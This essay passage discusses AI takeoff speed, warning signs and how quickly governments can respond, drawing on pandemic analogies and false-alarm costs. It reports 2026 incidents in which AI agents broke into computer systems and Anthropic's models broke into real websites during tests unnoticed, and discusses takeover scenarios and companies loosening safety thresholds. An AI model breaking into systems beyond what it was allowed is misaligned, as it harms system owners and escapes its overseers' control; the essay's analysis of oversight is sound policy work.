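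Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition of a "slow takeoff" in AI, in which the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, a two-year doubling would come next, and governments would have six years to react before the one-year doubling began.

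The argument that weaker versions of a technology come first is least convincing when few people are trying to build it. No weaker version of the atomic bomb was on the market in 1943, because only governments at war were building one, in secret. AI looks more like the competitive case, since several companies are spending heavily and releasing models every few months. Weaker AI systems have come first and been released publicly, and they write software, prove theorems, and lead a quarter of one company's research on their successors.

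The economic half of the prediction has not come true so far. World output is growing at about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. New methods also spread through companies slowly, as Narayanan argued, so output is a late indicator of what AI can do. A company could use its best models mainly to build better ones, and outsiders would see little of this in national statistics.

Christiano has grown much more worried. He now sits on OpenAI's board, and Mother Jones reports that in November 2026, speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that he has called for a pause until safety and security are in much better shape. If AI did take over within a year, the world economy would have had no time to double over four years first, so the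 takeoff would be fast by his own definition.

Mother Jones describes his six-month scenario as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom think such dangers are more likely to be a few years away. OpenAI published evidence against it that month. Its data, richer than what METR could disclose about Anthropic, showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure.

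### Small disasters as warnings

A society that ignores charts of technological progress may still learn from accidents, and one calculation makes it look as though there would be plenty of time to do so. California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, about 1.2 billion deaths, is 24.5 doublings higher. If the worst possible death toll rose in proportion to a capability that doubles every seven months, it would take about 14 years to go from the first threshold to the second.

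But deaths need not rise in proportion. A pathogen that infects fewer than one new person per case dies out after a small outbreak, while one that infects slightly more than one can spread around the world. There are almost no outcomes in between, and the reproduction factor of Fermi's pile had the same kind of threshold. The small disasters before a pandemic are therefore outbreaks of other, less infectious diseases, and people can easily take them as proof that such outbreaks die out.

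Many governments made poor use of a clear warning about Covid-19. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest formal alert, on 30 January 2020. Britain locked down 53 days later, on 23 March. Britain's public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England in the first wave, roughly half of those lost. British case counts were doubling every 2.76 days, a rate at which cases grow nearly sixfold in a week. The estimated reduction in deaths is smaller than this growth would suggest, probably because people had already begun to stay at home.

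Governments that waited for deaths before acting were relying on a very late signal. Suppose a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection. The first death then implies about 100 infections three weeks earlier. If infections double every 2.76 days, almost 20,000 people have caught the disease by the day of that death.

Countries that had recently been hurt by a related disease did better against COVID-19. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, Taiwan set up a central command for outbreaks. South Korea lost 38 people to MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, and afterwards changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. By early March 2020 it was testing more than 10,000 people a day. European governments knew about both epidemics, but few of their citizens had caught either disease. People seem to learn from small disasters mainly when they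 go through them themselves.

The AI industry had its own small disasters in 2026, when AI agents broke into computer systems several times. The industry learned some lessons quickly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. OpenAI's accident also served as a warning to Anthropic, which searched its old records and found that its own models had broken into real websites during tests without anyone noticing at the time.

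On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. That month, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The AI Tipping Point* of a "struggle to turn warnings into action". METR found no sign that progress at Anthropic had slowed by the end of October, though seven weeks is very little time to arrange a worldwide slowdown.

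A fault can last much longer when it causes no visible harm. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web. If models' time horizons, as measured by METR, doubled every 131 days, they grew about sixfold before the fault was corrected.

The American government has also acted on what AI models could do, without waiting for a disaster. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because of their cyberattack capabilities, and then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while evaluators examined it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A response that takes weeks is much easier to justify than one that takes years, because it can wait until the danger is close.

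### What false alarms cost

An alarm that sounds at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level will often be wrong. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being on its way in any given year, and a warning system catches 90% of real dangers but also goes off in 10% of the years when there is none. In a hundred years it would go off about twice for real dangers and about ten times when there was no danger, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

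The system can still be useful. If a response would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth making whenever its cost is below about a sixth of the harm. For a catastrophe that threatens millions of people, almost any response meets that condition. The loss of trust from false alarms is harder to measure. If each false alarm makes a fifth of the people who would have heeded the next one stop listening, only about a third are left after five.

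In 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The American government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached about 45 million people before it stopped in December. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a paralysing nerve disorder in roughly one person in 100,000. The episode hurt officials' reputations for years, but they had little choice but to decide early. Making the vaccine took months, and if they had waited for more evidence, a real pandemic would have reached most of the country before the first dose was ready.

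People still joke about one early alarm over AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, which had a time horizon of about two seconds, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake text in bulk. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was exaggerated for GPT-2, but OpenAI was only a few years early about where the trend was heading, because cheap machine-written text flooded the internet after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

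A badly calibrated chart can also cause false alarms. If Naam is right about the gap between METR's chart and real work, an alarm based on the chart would come about five doublings too early, or about three years at a seven-month doubling time. If a company stopped development because of that alarm, other companies might use those three years to catch up, and patients would wait longer for any medicines the technology would have produced.

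### Trends or events

Acting on a trend leaves more time than waiting for an event, such as an accident or the first death, but it depends on a forecast. People agree that an event has happened. Most technologies stay near their trends, and only ten events in Grace's study produced large, robust jumps, so a chart will usually give some warning. Charts would also have given several false warnings, because the trends in nuclear power stations, aircraft speeds and the world's population all broke after holding for years.

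The formula suggests sorting responses by how long they take, as a compromise. The table uses the same three-month delay as before and rough guesses for the time each response needs.

| Response | Time needed | Must start at, if the danger doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a model | 1 month | 67% of the dangerous level | 45% |
| Emergency regulations | 6 months | 41% | 17% |
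| A new law, or a major security programme | 18 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| An international treaty | 5 years | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

Quick responses can wait for strong evidence, perhaps even for an event, but slow ones have to start based on a trend alone. No alarm could sensibly go off at 0.0004% of the dangerous level, because nobody would recognise the danger at that stage. A treaty that takes five years can therefore be ready in time only if diplomats begin before any alarm, or if somebody slows the technology down. The same is true of protections such as clean indoor air, which would be worth having even if the danger never came.

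Officials can also do much of the early work, such as drafting a regulation and agreeing when it will take effect, without imposing the regulation on anyone. If drafting in advance cut the time for a new law from 18 months to nine, an alarm for something that doubles every 3.5 months could be set at one eleventh of the dangerous level instead of one sixty-fourth. A false alarm would then waste some civil servants' time.

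Slowing the technology has an even larger effect. If the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to seven, only half as many doublings fit into the same 21 months, so the alarm for an 18-month response can come at one eighth of the dangerous level instead of one sixty-fourth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing AI development to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. But a slowdown needs rival companies and governments to agree, and reaching that agreement is itself slow.

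Triggers based on trends work best if people set them before anyone knows whom they will inconvenience. thezvi expects AI companies instead to adjust a threshold, or find some way to ignore it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and reworded the automated-research threshold in April. Both changes may have been improvements, but a company that writes the threshold, takes the measurements and decides what to publish can easily find a reason to delay acting on it.

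Outside evaluators would help with this and would also shorten the delay. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like its own employees'. With that access, they could in principle report a crossing within weeks, but they would still need the company's permission to be there. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic offered a job to one of the researchers investigating it. The researcher declined, and METR's rules now require anyone in that position to step aside.
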